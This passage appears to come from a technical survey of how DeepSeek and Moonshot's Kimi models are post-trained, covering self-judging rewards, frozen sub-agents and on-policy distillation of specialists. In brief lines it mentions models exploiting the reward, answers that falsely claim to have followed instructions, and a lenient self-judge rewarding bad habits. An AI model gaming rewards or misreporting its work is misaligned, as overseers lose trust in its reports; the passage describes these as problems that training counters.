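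The team also tested a procedure that used less compute, in which the model revised one proof up to seven times and stopped when it gave the proof full marks. Scores improved with more revisions, and the proofs that the model rated highest scored above its average. But the team's own judge awarded those scores, and the team had trained the writer to score well with that judge, so the competition results are stronger evidence. None of the tests compares this design with one that shares weights throughout.

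DeepSeek later combined self-checking with a formal proof checker, whose standard is fixed. For the 2025 Putnam problems, *DeepSeek-V4* describes a system that writes solutions in ordinary language, filters them by its own judgment and uses those that pass to guide formal proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The system scored 120 out of 120. A mistake in self-checking could waste effort, but it could not make a false proof count as correct.

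### Kimi: a self-judge tied to checkable tasks

Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, also used self-judging. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) reports that Kimi K2, the company's 2025 model with about a trillion parameters, judged its own answers to open-ended tasks against marking guides.

K2 first learned to judge answers by training on preference data during supervised fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning, it wrote several answers to a prompt and compared them in pairs using a set of criteria. Some criteria expressed the general values Moonshot wanted in an assistant, some targeted known ways of exploiting the reward, and human annotators wrote others for particular kinds of prompt. The model could weigh most of these criteria against what it had already learned about good answers.

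Moonshot kept updating the judge on tasks with checkable answers, so that its judgments stayed tied to an outside standard. For example, if K2 writes two solutions to a maths problem and a program finds that only one is right, training can correct a judge that prefers the wrong one. The updates used checked answers from the current version of the actor, and Moonshot expected the improvement to carry over to tasks like creative writing.

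This arrangement should keep the judge familiar with the actor's latest answers, and it ties training to a fact that neither role can change. But accuracy on maths may not make a model a better judge of a short story, so preference data and human criteria probably matter most where no program can check the answer.

K2 did some of the judging itself, but Moonshot trained a separate model to find sentences with factual claims that the supplied material did not support, and used that model's verdicts as a reward. Moonshot also added a check for answers that falsely claimed to have followed an instruction.

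Its successor, Kimi K2.5, uses generative judges for more kinds of work, including programming, web search and producing documents and other files. The judges assess qualities such as helpfulness, relevance and appearance, and their assessments supplement the reward from any automatic check. Moonshot uses several marking guides so that the actor cannot adapt to just one. *Kimi K2.5* mentions that the judge is itself optimised but does not specify whether it shares the actor's weights.

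On one set of tasks, the model judging Kimi K2.5 is clearly a different one. Moonshot generated complex visual puzzles and used the older Kimi K2 to check K2.5's answers. The two models are closely related, because K2.5's training continued from a late version of K2.

The reports therefore cover most of the range from a separate judge to a fully shared one:

| Model and task | Judge | Shares the actor's weights? | Does the judge change? |
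|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, all tasks | Reward model with 6 billion parameters | No | Not while the actor trains |
| DeepSeekMath-V2, proofs (Shao and colleagues) | Trained proof judge | No, but the two merge between rounds | Between rounds |
| Kimi K2, open-ended tasks | K2 itself | Same model, though possibly a separate copy | Yes, using checkable tasks |
| Kimi K2.5, open-ended tasks (*Kimi K2.5*) | Generative reward models | Not specified | Yes, schedule not specified |
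| Kimi K2.5, visual puzzles (*Kimi K2.5*) | Kimi K2 | No | Not specified |
| DeepSeek-V4, hard-to-check tasks (*DeepSeek-V4*) | The actor | Yes | Yes |

### Why Kimi K2.5 freezes its sub-agents

K2.5 can also split a large task among sub-agents that run in parallel. An orchestrator starts the sub-agents, assigns their work and combines their results. Moonshot trains only the orchestrator. The sub-agents are frozen copies of the model from earlier in its training, and the orchestrator treats their output like the result of a web search.

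*Kimi K2.5* gives two reasons for freezing the sub-agents while training the orchestrator. First, credit is hard to assign, because rewarding or penalising every sub-agent for the final result would reinforce some mistakes and discourage some good work. Second, training is more stable, because the orchestrator would have to keep adjusting if the sub-agents it was learning to use also changed.

Freezing does not remove every problem with the reward. An orchestrator may learn to do all the work itself, or to start many pointless sub-agents. Moonshot therefore uses

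reward = λ₁ × (reward for starting sub-agents) + λ₂ × (share of subtasks finished) + quality of the final result

and gradually reduces λ₁ and λ₂ to zero. The extra terms encourage the orchestrator to try parallel work early in training, but by the end only the final result counts.

The limit on an attempt's length also encourages useful division of labour. Length is measured as the orchestrator's steps plus those of the slowest sub-agent in each parallel group. If the orchestrator takes one step to start three sub-agents that need 5, 8 and 12 steps, the total is 13 instead of 26. Adding sub-agents lowers the total only if it shortens the longest job.

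On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, K2.5 scored 78.4% with sub-agents and 60.6% without them. The best single-agent setup, which cleared old material from its working text, scored 74.9%, 3.5 points below the score with sub-agents. On a test of wide searches, sub-agents raised the score from 72.7% to 79.0% and cut waiting time by up to a factor of 4.5.

These comparisons show that using sub-agents helps, but they do not test whether freezing them does. To test that, Moonshot would also have to train the sub-agents together with the orchestrator. The orchestrator experiments by Zeng and colleagues offer some indirect support for freezing, since joint training brought no clear gain, although their models were far smaller.

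### Specialists by subject, merged into one model

DeepSeek-V4 combines its self-judging with a large set of separate models. DeepSeek trains one specialist for each subject, such as maths, programming, tool use or following instructions, first with supervised fine-tuning on examples from that subject and then with GRPO, using rewards suited to it. It also trains different specialists for different amounts of reasoning, with stricter or looser limits on length. DeepSeek then trains a single model to imitate more than ten of these specialists.

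This is specialisation by subject rather than by role. A maths specialist and a programming specialist answer different prompts, but both are actors, and either could also judge its own answers. An actor and a judge do different jobs on the same prompt. A developer can therefore use many specialists without a separate judge, as DeepSeek seems to do for hard-to-check tasks.

The merging method is on-policy distillation. In distillation, a student model learns from the probabilities that a teacher assigns to each possible next token. The on-policy version uses text that the student writes:

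1. The student answers a prompt.
2. A specialist reads that answer and computes, at each position, the probabilities it would have given to every possible next token.
3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the specialist's.

Because the student wrote the text, it gets guidance on situations its own choices lead to, including its mistakes. If it only copied the teacher's answers, it might never learn how to continue after an error the teacher does not make.

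The training objective is

loss = Σᵢ *w*ᵢ × KL(student ‖ specialist *i*)

where *w*ᵢ is the weight given to specialist *i*. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. At one position in the text, it is

KL = Σᵥ *p*(*v*) × log( *p*(*v*) / *q*(*v*) )

where *p*(*v*) is the student's probability for token *v*, *q*(*v*) is the specialist's, and the sum covers every token in the vocabulary. Suppose only two tokens are possible. The student gives each a probability of 0.5, while the specialist gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence is 0.51. If the student moves to 0.8 and 0.2, it falls to 0.04, and it reaches zero when the two models agree.

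Earlier systems often saved computation by comparing probabilities only for the token the student generated. In the example, the student gets a signal of +0.59 if it generated the first token and −1.61 if it generated the second. These signals are correct on average but individually noisy, and *DeepSeek-V4* reports that the noise often makes training unstable. DeepSeek therefore compares the probabilities of all possible tokens.

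Ten specialist teachers the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro would take about 8 terabytes of memory, even at half a byte per parameter. DeepSeek keeps its specialists in shared storage and loads each one when it is needed to train the student. Because the vocabulary has more than 100,000 tokens, the system saves the output of each specialist's last layer instead of every probability, and recomputes the probabilities from that output. It also sorts the training examples by teacher, so it loads the component that turns each specialist's saved output into probabilities only once per small batch.

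DeepSeek's previous pipeline had a final stage of reinforcement learning that mixed the subjects together, which distillation has replaced. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that distillation largely avoids the performance loss that often comes from mixed training or from merging weights directly. That would fit the evidence that training the same weights for different jobs can cause interference, but the report's evaluations do not compare distillation with the older method.

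Distillation also changes where self-judging can do harm. *DeepSeek-V4* describes its self-judge as part of specialist training. In the distillation stage, the final student is trained to match probabilities rather than to raise a score, so it gains nothing by judging more leniently. It can still learn bad habits from a specialist whose self-judge rewarded them.

Other developers have adopted the same approach. *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* (2026), from the video company Kuaishou, describes five specialist models, one each for software engineering, web development, command-line work, web search and general tasks. Each went through its own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning before on-policy distillation combined them.

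Moonshot followed with a 2.8-trillion-parameter model in July 2026. *Kimi K3* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on general tasks, programming and tool use, at several levels of reasoning effort. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* and study notes by Diogenes, in *Kimi K3*, Moonshot trained a specialist for each of the three subjects at each of three effort levels, then distilled the nine specialists into one model.

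The same method could in principle merge an actor and a judge, with one teacher for answering prompts and another for judging prompts. Shao and colleagues merged those two roles by rejection fine-tuning instead. *DeepSeek-V4* does not specify whether its distillation included judging prompts, but the final model judged proofs nearly as well as GPT-5.5 in a test by Kong and colleagues.
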